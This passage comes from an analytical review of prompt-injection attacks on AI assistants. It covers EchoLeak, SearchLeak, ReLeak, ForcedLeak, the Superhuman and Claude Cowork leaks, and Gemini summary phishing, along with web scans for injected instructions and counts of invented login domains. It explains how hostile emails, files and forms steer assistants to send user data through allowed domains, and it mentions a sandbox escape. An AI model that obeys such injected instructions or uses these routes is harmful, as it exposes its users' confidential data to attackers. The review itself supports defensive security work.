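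*EchoLeak*, which does not promote a product, takes a similar view. It proposes that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the employee asks for it. The study acknowledges that this kind of separation would make Copilot ignore some relevant information. The loss would be considerable for people whose email comes mostly from customers and suppliers.

Aim Labs reported the leak in January 2025. Microsoft began to address it in April, completed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed its findings. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, which relies on public reports for what Microsoft changed, states that Copilot now strips the missed link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that organisations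 can restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

### Bing as a relay

The policy that Aim Labs printed in 2025 also listed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A year later, the security company Varonis showed that Bing could be used in the same way as Teams. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that Bing users can search by image by giving the web address of a picture, which Bing's servers then fetch. In the demonstration, the browser sent Bing a permitted request, and Bing's servers then requested an address containing the subject line of one of the victim's emails. Subject lines alone can be valuable because many services put login codes in them.

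Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak began with the victim clicking a link to Copilot's own search page. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that check links for phishing had no reason to block it. Varonis had already found this technique in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the version for organisations, which was supposed to have additional safeguards.

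Expert Insights reports that the US National Vulnerability Database assessed the flaw as needing no user interaction and scored it 7.5, above Microsoft's 6.5. Taler writes that Microsoft also gave it a maximum severity rating of "critical".

Varonis recommends that security teams review their allowlists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. This test is more useful than checking whether a domain is reputable, since Bing and Teams both are. But it is hard to apply from outside the service, because a service can fetch addresses as a small part of another function, and its public description may not mention this.

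The EchoLeak team, renamed Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Labs' parent company, published again on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three routes. Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question.

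| Route | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser loaded an image from Copilot's reply, and Bing passed the address to an outside server | 15 November 2026 |
| Generated file | Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link | 11 November 2026 |
| Program code | Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |

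The image route is the closest to the earlier cases. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, compares it to SearchLeak, which needed at least one click. Varonis had described SearchLeak as fixed in June, and Cato sent Microsoft its three reports between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft's changes after SearchLeak had not stopped Bing from forwarding data out of Copilot's replies.

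A stricter image policy would not have stopped the other two routes, because neither depended on the browser that displayed the reply. In Cato's tests of the file route, Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee who noticed something odd and closed the chat could still have lost the data.

The code route used Copilot's ability to run short programs in a sandbox, an area isolated from other systems. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that Microsoft's documentation said this sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. Cato's researchers got through the isolation. According to Antipov, the severity score for this flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build with two other Microsoft tools can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaws extended to those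 agents.

Cato complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed all three routes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The code route took four to seven weeks to fix and the image route 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when Cato reported each flaw. The complaint is strongest where the new leaks repeated the old one. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and a trusted Microsoft service again forwarded an image request. The complaint is weaker for generated files and code, where the attackers exploited newer abilities of Copilot.

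Cato's deeper objection is that Copilot still could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. No vendor has solved this problem, so it is a harsh standard for one company's year of work. Closing individual routes also follows from Microsoft's own distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences. But Microsoft must then find the routes before attackers do, including those it creates by giving Copilot new abilities, and here an outside team found three within a month.

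### Allowed domains that store data for anyone

An attacker can also collect data directly from an allowed service, without needing it to forward a request. Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, had a content security policy that blocked images from unfamiliar servers but allowed the Google domain that hosts both documents and Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that Google Forms can accept answers included in a web address. The assistant's reply presented such an address as an image, and when the user's browser tried to load it, the browser submitted the user's emails to the attacker's form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies the policy's allowing that domain as the root cause.

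The attack worked when a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, one of the most common uses of such an assistant. The user did not need to open the hostile email. PromptArmor obtained the full contents of several emails from one reply, including financial, legal and medical information, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test. This was much more data than in Samoilenko's early attack on ChatGPT, which could extract a single password only with difficulty.

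Superhuman responded unusually fast. PromptArmor reported the problem on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, deployed a first fix on Tuesday, and had deployed fixes for its other products by 18 December. When PromptArmor reported further findings in the new year, Superhuman patched those within a week.

Several of the other findings involved no allowlist. Superhuman Go, a newer agent from the same company, loaded images from the attacker's server. The email assistant could also search the web, and an injected instruction could make it open any address, including one containing the contents of emails. No image policy could have stopped that, so a company can correct its image policy and still have a zero-click leak in the same product.

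Google Forms appeared again in April 2026, when PromptArmor reported a leak from an expanded version of OpenAI's Codex that also handles everyday tasks such as sorting email. *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* does not mention any restriction on images, so this case is evidence that Google Forms is a convenient destination for attackers, but not that another allowlist failed. HackerOne, which received the report for OpenAI, took 23 days to confirm the vulnerability. OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published on 21 May.

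Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its own services. Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday work on a user's files, runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer kept separate from the real one. By default, it can contact only a short list of domains. Willison notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) that Anthropic included this restriction partly to protect users from data theft by prompt injection. The list included the domain of Anthropic's developer API, which offers file storage.

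PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that began with a document the user had added to the conversation. The document contained a hostile instruction in text too small and pale to see. The instruction supplied the API key for the attacker's Anthropic developer account, which anyone can open, and the agent uploaded the user's file to that account. Nobody had to approve the upload. The file in the demonstration was a property loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers.

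PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test with a different task, it also successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better. Trained refusal failed in both tests, so the network restriction matters more.

The mistake was the same as Superhuman's, although no image or link was involved. A domain name identifies the company that runs a service, but not which of its customers will receive the data. A restriction on accounts would have been more precise. If the virtual machine had allowed uploads only with the user's own credentials, the attacker's key would not have worked.

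Anthropic already knew about the flaw when it released Cowork in January 2026. Rehberger had reported it in Claude's ordinary chat service in 2025, and Anthropic had closed the report. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the company confirmed on 30 October 2025 that such leaks were in scope for its reporting programme and that it should have kept the report open. PromptArmor found the flaw still present two days after Cowork's release.

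Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this is unfair to non-programmers, particularly since Anthropic was promoting Cowork for tasks like organising a desktop while advising users not to give it sensitive files. After PromptArmor published, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files.

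### An allowed domain whose registration had lapsed

The security company Noma got data out of Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents that work with customer records, through a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire but still listed in its content security policy. Noma bought the domain for about five dollars, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, and from then on browsers would load images from Noma's server as if it belonged to Salesforce.

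The instruction entered through a form on a company's public website where potential customers leave their details. Salesforce stores each submission as a sales lead. When Agentforce later processed the lead at an employee's request, it also followed the hidden instruction, looked up other leads and put their details into an image address. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes Noma as blaming weak checks on context, an overly permissive model and the gap in the image policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the severity as 9.4 out of 10.

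Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, as Willison describes, audited and corrected the list. It then added a second control, Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from producing links to domains outside an approved list. Salesforce was enforcing this by 8 September, six weeks after the report, and Noma published on 25 September.

Trusted URLs also covers ordinary links, which the image policy did not. But it is another domain allowlist and would fail in the same way if an approved domain expired, so maintaining the approved domains matters at least as much as the extra check. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes Noma as saying that the new controls were meant to ensure the trusted domains were properly maintained.

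The Salesforce failure is difficult to catch in a security review. The Teams and Bing relays existed in working services that somebody could have tested, but Salesforce's list of allowed domains may have been entirely correct when the company wrote it and could become dangerous without any change to Agentforce. Only a regular check of who owns each domain would have revealed the problem.

### Filters that missed a notation or acted too late

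Both allowlists and filters failed in these cases. Microsoft's link filter in EchoLeak and its output filter in SearchLeak were both meant to make a reply harmless before the browser acted on it. They failed for different reasons, both of which come from how applications display a reply.

The EchoLeak filter looked for links in the markdown that the model had written. Such a filter has to recognise every notation that the application converts into a link or image, because any notation it misses can get through and become a working one. Adding the missing notation to the filter closes that gap, but there may be others.

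Developers can avoid much of this by checking the reply after the application converts it to HTML. The conversion turns every markdown notation for an image into the same HTML element, and developers can then check the address the browser is about to load.

The SearchLeak filter did deal with HTML, but it ran too late. Copilot, like most assistants, displays a reply while the model is still writing it. Microsoft's filter wrapped the reply so that the browser would treat any HTML in it as plain text, but only once the reply was finished. Before then, the browser processed an image tag as real HTML and immediately requested the image, which sent the data. The filter later converted the tag to harmless text, so inspecting the finished reply would not have revealed the leak.

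Taler advises treating every piece of a reply as untrusted while it is arriving and cleaning it when it is displayed. This takes more care than cleaning a complete text, because an address may arrive in several pieces and a filter may have to hold back the first until the rest arrive. Microsoft could also have waited for the complete reply before showing anything, but the assistant would have seemed slower.

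Neither filter failure was enough by itself, because the content security policy still stopped the browser from contacting the attacker directly. In both cases the researchers also had to find a relay. Taler states that each of SearchLeak's three weaknesses was necessary, while *EchoLeak* emphasises that all of Microsoft's layers failed "under modest adversarial pressure". Both descriptions are fair, because several imperfect layers make an attack take more work, but an attacker can work on them one at a time. The owner may not learn that the first layer has failed until an attacker has got through the last.

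### What domain allowlists achieve

These cases suggest that an allowlist makes data theft harder, even when it doesn't prevent it. In products without one, a researcher could send the data to any server. EchoLeak's finders had to search Microsoft's services for a route, and Ravia calls part of that search tedious. The SharePoint route they found first would have required an invitation that most employees would probably have ignored. Disclosure reports understate the benefit of allowlists because a researcher who gives up trying to get past one usually has nothing to publish.

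The protection holds only while every allowed destination meets three conditions: it must not forward requests to other addresses, store data where an outsider can collect it, or come under someone else's control. The first condition failed in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image route, the second in Superhuman and Claude Cowork, and the third in ForcedLeak.

The conditions are hard to verify for a large domain. Different teams may run dozens of services under one name, and a new feature can turn a harmless host into a relay without anyone editing the list. *EchoLeak* recommends that developers block everything by default and allow only the application's own domains, without entries that cover all subdomains. That would shorten most lists and exclude Google Forms. It would not necessarily have stopped the leaks at Microsoft and Anthropic, because Teams, Bing and Anthropic's file storage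 belonged to the vendors themselves. Even the short list for Bing Chat in 2023 consisted of Bing domains, though not necessarily the ones that later forwarded data.

The recommendation comes with a table predicting which defences would stop which steps of EchoLeak. According to the table, a strict content security policy would block the relay, and so would a proxy that loads only images whose addresses the application has signed. These are informed expectations, because the study is an analysis of public information and its limitations section states that no experiments were run, although the text beside the table refers to "our tests".

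GitHub loads outside images through its own proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, so a model cannot simply make up a working address. In 2025 the security company Legit Security got private source code out of GitHub's Copilot Chat by using addresses that GitHub had signed beforehand, an attack it called CamoLeak. A signature showed only that GitHub had processed an address, so requesting a signed address could still leak data. GitHub responded by disabling images in Copilot Chat.

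Switching images off removes the need to decide which images are safe, and it makes the browser's image allowlist irrelevant to that chat. Losing images matters little for a coding assistant, whose answers are mostly text and code, but more for a shopping or travel assistant, or for any product that draws charts and pictures on request. Data can also still leave through links and through routes that never pass through the reply, such as Superhuman's web search and the background processing of Copilot's files.

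Products that keep images or web access need rules narrower than a domain name, so that developers can permit a useful service without permitting everything else on the same domain. Developers can limit an allowlist entry to the part of a site that serves images, tie uploads to the user's own account, or check the whole address. OpenAI proposes checking the whole address because it considers lists of trusted sites insufficient.

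Narrower rules are becoming more valuable because searching for exceptions is getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases against Copilot, analyse its refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work, and so can vendors that want to check their own lists first.

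## Phishing through an assistant's answer and attacks seen in use

The best-documented losses from assistants' answers occurred when readers were lured into calling a fake phone number or installing malware. Criminals have also used an assistant to spread malicious links.

### How a lure in an answer differs from one in an email

Many email users have learned to distrust unexpected messages, and they can check the sender's address. Mail providers also remove most phishing before anyone sees it. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. An assistant's answer has no sender to check and passes through no mail filter. It also appears in a product the reader chose, in response to the reader's own request.

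*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people may be less careful with an assistant. First, someone who receives an unexpected email has reason to ask whether it is safe, but someone who has given an agent a task mostly wants to know whether the task is done. Second, the attacker deceives the agent, which passes the deception on, so the user never deals with the attacker directly and does not apply their usual caution with strangers.

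### Experiments on trust and noticing

Li and colleagues tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or finding a software library, with an agent the researchers had compromised. The participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

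Among participants who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. This rose to 20% when every reply carried a reminder, and to 25% when participants had to dismiss an alert that interrupted their work. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened. The finding that few people noticed is more certain than the differences between warnings, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but the figures beside these results suggest groups of 183, 60 and 60.

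Technical knowledge did not help. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed, while 8.1% of the other participants did. Each task had few participants, but the researchers suggest a plausible explanation, which is that experts judged the quality of what the agent produced and took the process behind it for granted.

In a smaller experiment, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), researchers told 15 people that they were trying out a new chatbot for advice on computer security. The participants received advice on subjects such as passwords and antivirus software from both a good chatbot and a bad one, and the researchers examined what they did next. The quotation in the title suggests that at least one participant acted on advice they doubted, but 15 people are too few to show how common this is.

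Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied links directly, which neither earlier experiment did. Their 4,927 participants were chosen to represent US adults. They read answers to questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same information, but the researchers presented it to some as ordinary search results and to others as AI-generated, with or without links to references. In some of the answers with links, the references were broken or invented.

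On average, people trusted the information slightly less when they believed that AI had produced it. Only this result changed in statistical significance when Li and Aral rechecked their analysis with another method. Adding links raised trust in the AI answers by the same amount whether or not the references were real. People also clicked more when an answer had links. Those who reported more trust in the answers clicked more and spent less time examining them, but the researchers did not assign trust at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

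These results support the claim that a link makes an AI answer more convincing even if it leads nowhere, but not the broader claim that people trust assistants more than other sources. None of the experiments tested the broader claim directly by putting the same hostile link in an email and in an assistant's answer and comparing how many people followed it. Li and Aral's invalid links were also useless rather than dangerous, and their questions concerned public affairs. People may behave differently when they urgently need to log in or reach an airline.

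### A false security warning in a Gemini summary

In July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) showed that an email could make Google's Gemini assistant display a false security warning. Figueroa published the finding for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in AI products. The email contained an instruction in text that Gmail displayed as blank space. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that their Gmail password had been stolen and gave a telephone number to call.

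Gmail's filters and the recipient both judged the email by its visible content, which was harmless, but Gemini read the underlying code, including the invisible part. TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* notes that the email also had no attachment to arouse suspicion. It did not need a link either, so checks on web addresses would have had nothing to examine. The summary did not separate Gemini's own words from those of the email, so the warning looked as if it came from Google.

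Figueroa rated the risk as moderate, because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but each recipient had to ask for a summary and then make the phone call. He noted that the technique still worked even though Google had published mitigations after similar reports in 2024. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google responded that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack.

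Figueroa recommends that providers remove invisible text before the model reads an email and visually separate AI-generated text from quoted material. He also advises companies to scan finished summaries for telephone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Removing invisible text would have stopped this demonstration even if the model followed any instructions it read. Scanning summaries would also cover visible instructions, but it would flag summaries of many genuine emails, since banks and employers send real security notices that contain telephone numbers.

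### Hostile links from Grok and Bing

By September 2025, criminals were using another assistant to spread links. The social network X allows only text, images and videos in promoted posts, to keep out malicious links. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reports that advertisers got around this rule with the help of Grok, X's own AI assistant. Nati Tal of the security company Guardio Labs discovered the practice and called it "Grokking".

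The advertisers promoted adult videos as bait and put the link in the small source field below each video. Tal wrote in a post quoted by ForkLog that X did not scan that field for malicious links. The advertisers then got Grok to repeat the link in a public reply, so X's own assistant appeared to endorse it. Paid promotion gave the posts hundreds of thousands of impressions, which measure how often the posts appeared on screens, not how many people followed the link. Tal reported the attack to X.

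The attack only required Grok to repeat what a post contained, not to obey a hidden instruction, so training a model to refuse injected instructions would not address the problem. X had restricted what advertisers could publish but had not applied the same restriction to what Grok published for them.

In February 2026 the security company Huntress found a victim of a fake installer for OpenClaw, the AI agent whose link previews PromptArmor had tested. TechRadar's *Hackers exploit OpenClaw to spread malware via GitHub* quotes Huntress as saying that the user searched Bing for a Windows version and that Bing's AI suggestion linked directly to the fake installer. The user downloaded and ran it. TechRadar also describes the case as a malicious advertising campaign on Bing, but the Huntress passage it quotes is about the AI suggestion.

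The program could steal passwords and OpenClaw's configuration files. It was on GitHub from 2 to 10 February. Security Boulevard's *Latest OpenClaw Security Risk* (2026) quotes Huntress as thinking it "highly likely" that there would have been more victims without its report and GitHub's quick removal of the files. Checking the domain would not have helped the user, because GitHub is a reputable site that hosts files for anyone. Superhuman's image policy had the same weakness when it allowed the domain that hosts Google Forms.

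### Scam telephone numbers in AI answers

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, searched Google for a cruise line's customer service number so he could book a shuttle to the ship. He called a number that he says appeared in an AI Overview, the AI-generated answer that Google places above some search results. The person who answered knew the prices and pickup points for the cruise line's shuttles in Venice. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Two fraudulent charges appeared the next day, and he cancelled the card and had the charges reversed.

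The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports this case. The reporter and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney's. Apart from this finding, the only evidence that AI was involved is Rivlin's account of where he saw the number.

Criminals have long posted on review sites and message boards that a phone number they control belongs to a well-known company, and search systems treat frequent repetition as a sign that the claim is true. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, had found such numbers in ordinary Google results a year earlier. People who know Google in detail told her that it had taken about 22 minutes to get a false business number into a prominent position.

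AI therefore did not create this fraud, but it may remove some of the clues that used to expose it. Someone reading ordinary search results can see that a phone number comes from an obscure forum, while an AI answer may present the number without its source. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, as saying that AI summaries "effectively 'launder' misinformation into authoritative answers". No published figures show whether more people have lost money since AI answers became common.

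Google told The Washington Post that its AI Overviews and search results work well for common customer service searches, that it had acted on several of the examples, and that it was working on rarer ones. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to have been removed, and that its information could take time to update. Both replies concern correcting false numbers after they have appeared. Blumenthal and Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, wanted Google to take business numbers only from databases it has already checked. This would be a form of allowlist, which suits telephone numbers better than links because each company has only a few official numbers. Ray also thought people would be safer if AI Overviews did not appear for such searches.

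Reports continued after the Rivlin case. In December 2025 Aurascape, which sells security for AI systems, warned of false airline phone numbers in AI answers. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the affected products. The OECD incident entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) describes repeated cases with financial losses, but its summary is AI-generated and should not count as a separate investigation.

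A 2026 survey in Britain by the telephone company Virgin Media O2 found that about one in ten people always trusted a phone number that AI gave them, and 15% never checked it. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reports from the same survey that 13% said a search engine or AI tool had shown them a false customer service number, and 22% were unsure whether numbers they had found were genuine. The survey cannot show how much of this is due to AI, because the question also covered ordinary search and people who have been fooled may not know it. The company's casework is stronger evidence of harm. According to ISPreview, Virgin Media O2 has dealt with fraud cases in which customers called such numbers.

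An assistant can give a wrong phone number without an attacker having planted it. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave a number 99% of the time when asked for one, and ChatGPT 97%. The 36% covers every kind of error, so it does not measure fraud, but the results show that the assistants seldom declined to answer when they lacked a reliable number.

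### Scans of the web for injected instructions

Several teams have searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches by hand, or in groups of similar ones, to exclude pages that only discussed injections.

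This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Site owners had put four-fifths of these injections on their own sites, and fewer than 2% came from comments or other user contributions. The researchers found more through two services that scan internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387.

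Most of the injections were unrelated to theft or phishing. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. About a quarter were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and a fifth were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. These categories could overlap. Only 13 injections were meant to extract data. Nine of those targeted the system's own instructions, and four targeted other secrets.

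Lures were more common than theft, but 1,262 of them were copies of one text on a single host, so the raw count greatly overstates how widespread they were. That text told the AI system to send its user to another site. Another 1,521 injections were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or source, for instance by demanding a positive review.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised a page. Smaller models followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell which text belongs to the main content. A low rate can still matter to an attacker whose page reaches many readers, but most of the injections now on the web would probably fail.

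Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Many injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

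Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of malicious pages or their share of the total, so the rise could be a few pages or a few thousand. Google expects the attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as AI systems become more useful targets.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming picture. Its March 2026 report draws on data from the company's detection systems and concludes that attackers are actively using injections. The largest category was again irrelevant output, at 28.6% of detections, followed by attempts to destroy data at 14.2%. Attempts to promote a malicious site made up 8.1%, and unauthorised payments 6.2%. Unit 42 does not say how many detections these percentages represent. The figures in its text and chart also differ for attempts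 to get past AI content reviewers, with 9.5% in one and 5.5% in the other.

In one of Unit 42's cases, a site imitating a well-known betting company had ordinary visible text at the bottom of the page instructing AI systems to recommend it as the only trustworthy source. An assistant that obeyed would have sent its user to a phishing site. In another case, from December 2025, a page selling glasses with a false discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real reviewing system. It had little information about which attacks succeeded, so it graded the severity of each by what the attacker wanted.

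The reports differ in tone partly because the teams collected their material differently. Attempts to run destructive commands make up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, while Unit 42's figure for data destruction is 14.2%. Khodayari and colleagues used a general archive, which contains many harmless sites, whereas Unit 42 used a security company's systems, which are designed to find dangerous ones. Neither percentage describes what an ordinary user's assistant encounters.

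In the same week as Google's report, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten examples from live sites. Their aims include financial fraud, destruction of data and theft of API keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* treats the two reports as evidence of real-world attacks. The reports show that people are publishing such payloads, but ten examples cannot show how common they are, and neither report establishes that an assistant obeyed one.

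Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari's team all began by searching for familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. This makes crude injections much easier to find than careful ones. The email that Aim Labs used against Microsoft 365 Copilot never mentioned an AI and would probably not have matched. Google's finding that the attacks were unsophisticated may therefore be partly a result of its search method, which it acknowledges could miss unusual wording.

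The scans also did not cover the channels used in the most serious leaks that researchers have demonstrated. In those cases the instruction arrived in an email, a sales form, a workplace message or a file the user had added, none of which would be in a public web archive. Google runs Gmail and Gemini, but its report covers only the public archive. A count from a provider's own mail and conversation records would be much more informative, but it would raise privacy concerns.

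### What "no known exploitation" means

When vendors release a fix, they often say they know of no attacks. Google said this about the Gemini summaries, and Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The value of such a statement depends on whether the vendor had records that would show an attack and whether anyone searched them. Each party involved holds different records.

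| Party | What its records could show | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Every request or call that arrived | Little, but nobody else can see them |
| AI vendor | The hostile text, the reply and any use of tools, if it keeps them | What happened after the reader clicked or called |
| Mail provider | Emails with hidden instructions | What an assistant did with them |
| Relay or link preview service | The request it sent to the outside address | Why the address contained that data |
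| User's employer | The domains its computers contacted | Requests that the vendor's servers made |
| User | A strange reply, or a charge on a bank card | A leak through an invisible image |

A relay makes an attack especially hard for a company to detect. After an attack like EchoLeak, a company that searched its network records for unfamiliar domains would have found none, because its computers had contacted only Microsoft. In the ReLeak routes that ran entirely on Microsoft's servers, the company's computers would not have sent the data at all.

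The AI vendor is usually best placed to see these attacks, because its systems handle both the hostile text and the reply. Once a researcher has reported an attack, the vendor can also search stored replies for image addresses or links with the same unusual features. The search covers only the records it has kept, and some customers pay for an arrangement in which the vendor keeps very little. The results will also include researchers' own tests, which the vendor has to separate from real attacks.

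Google could in principle examine both the emails and the summaries in the Gemini case, so its statement is more credible than one from a company that can see only part of the process. It would be more credible still if Google said which records it had searched and for what dates. The same applies to Slack, which stores the messages its assistant reads but does not receive the request when a user clicks a link to an outside server.

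Rapid7 and OffSeq, which publish information about vulnerabilities in many companies' products, both reported no known exploitation of the Codex desktop app. Neither holds OpenAI's conversation records or the attackers' server logs. When several such services report no known attacks, they may all be relying on the same absence of public reports, so their statements may amount to only one piece of evidence.

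A lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. A large campaign that cost people money would probably become known, because victims notice missing money and complain to banks, telephone companies and newspapers. Rivlin discovered the fraud within a day and remembered where he had found the number. Huntress found the fake installer because a user ran it. But a company whose confidential emails were stolen through an invisible image might never notice, and if the information later helped a competitor, the company would have little reason to suspect its AI assistant.

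The public record contains more phishing than data theft, partly because phishing is easier to detect and also because it is easier to carry out. Posting a false telephone number on message boards requires no technical skill, while Aim Labs had to get past several of Microsoft's defences and search for a relay. The web scans found few theft attempts, which is consistent with criminals preferring the easier method, but the scans cover only attacks placed on public pages. For targeted theft through email and shared files, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. A vendor that has searched its records can strengthen that evidence considerably by publishing what it searched.

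## Counts of invented addresses, packages and references

Researchers can count a model's own errors by asking it thousands of questions and checking the answers. The counts cover three kinds of error: a reference that leads nowhere, an invented name that someone else now controls, and a citation of a legitimate page that does not support the claim. An outsider can take over a dead web address only if nobody owns its domain, so if a model invents a page on a bank's real domain, only the bank can put anything there.

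An invented name harms someone only if all five conditions in the table hold. Researchers have measured the earlier conditions much better than the later ones.

| Condition | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| A model produces the name | Many counts, mostly with prepared questions |
| The name recurs | Repeated questions and comparisons between models |
| An outsider can register it | Partial checks of package registries and domain records |
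| Someone registers it with harmful intent | A few cases, often with unclear motives |
| A user or AI agent follows it | Download counts for a few packages |

### Login addresses for well-known brands

In 2025 the internet security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and other industries. The questions were ordinary, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Rashid (2025) reports that the answers contained 131 host names on 97 domains. The correct brand owned 64 of the domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated legitimate businesses.

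Netcraft did not publish how many of the 28 domains were unregistered. A criminal could not simply have registered all 28, because parked domains already have owners. Rashid also concludes that more than one user in three could be sent to a site the brand doesn't own, but this does not follow from the figures, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gave a bank's real address in 99 answers and an invented one in the hundredth, Netcraft would count one right domain and one wrong one. The models did invent plausible login addresses in reply to innocent questions, especially for regional banks and credit unions, but the test did not measure how often a user would receive one.

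Netcraft ran a new test in June 2026 on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. Developers call this grounding. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* covers 2,905 answers about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Of the 20,706 links in the answers, 0.28% were malicious, and 1.7% of the answers contained at least one malicious link. All the malicious links led to live sites that attackers controlled. In one Copilot answer, the first link was a phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo.

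Netcraft says the risk has changed from invented domains to real hostile pages. The difference may be due as much to the products tested as to the passage of time, because the 2025 test used models without web search. Perplexity, which does search, had already recommended a fake Wells Fargo page in 2025. Netcraft also gives no new figure for invented domains. The 2025 percentages are an outdated description of assistants that search, but nobody has shown that grounding replies in search results removed the problem they measured.

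Grounding gives the model a real address to copy, so it has less need to guess. It also exposes the model to pages that criminals have written to attract it. Netcraft expects criminals to put more effort into these pages than into registering names that models invent. Netcraft sells a service that finds and removes such pages, but its prediction is plausible because a criminal with a page in the search results doesn't have to wait for a model to make a particular mistake.

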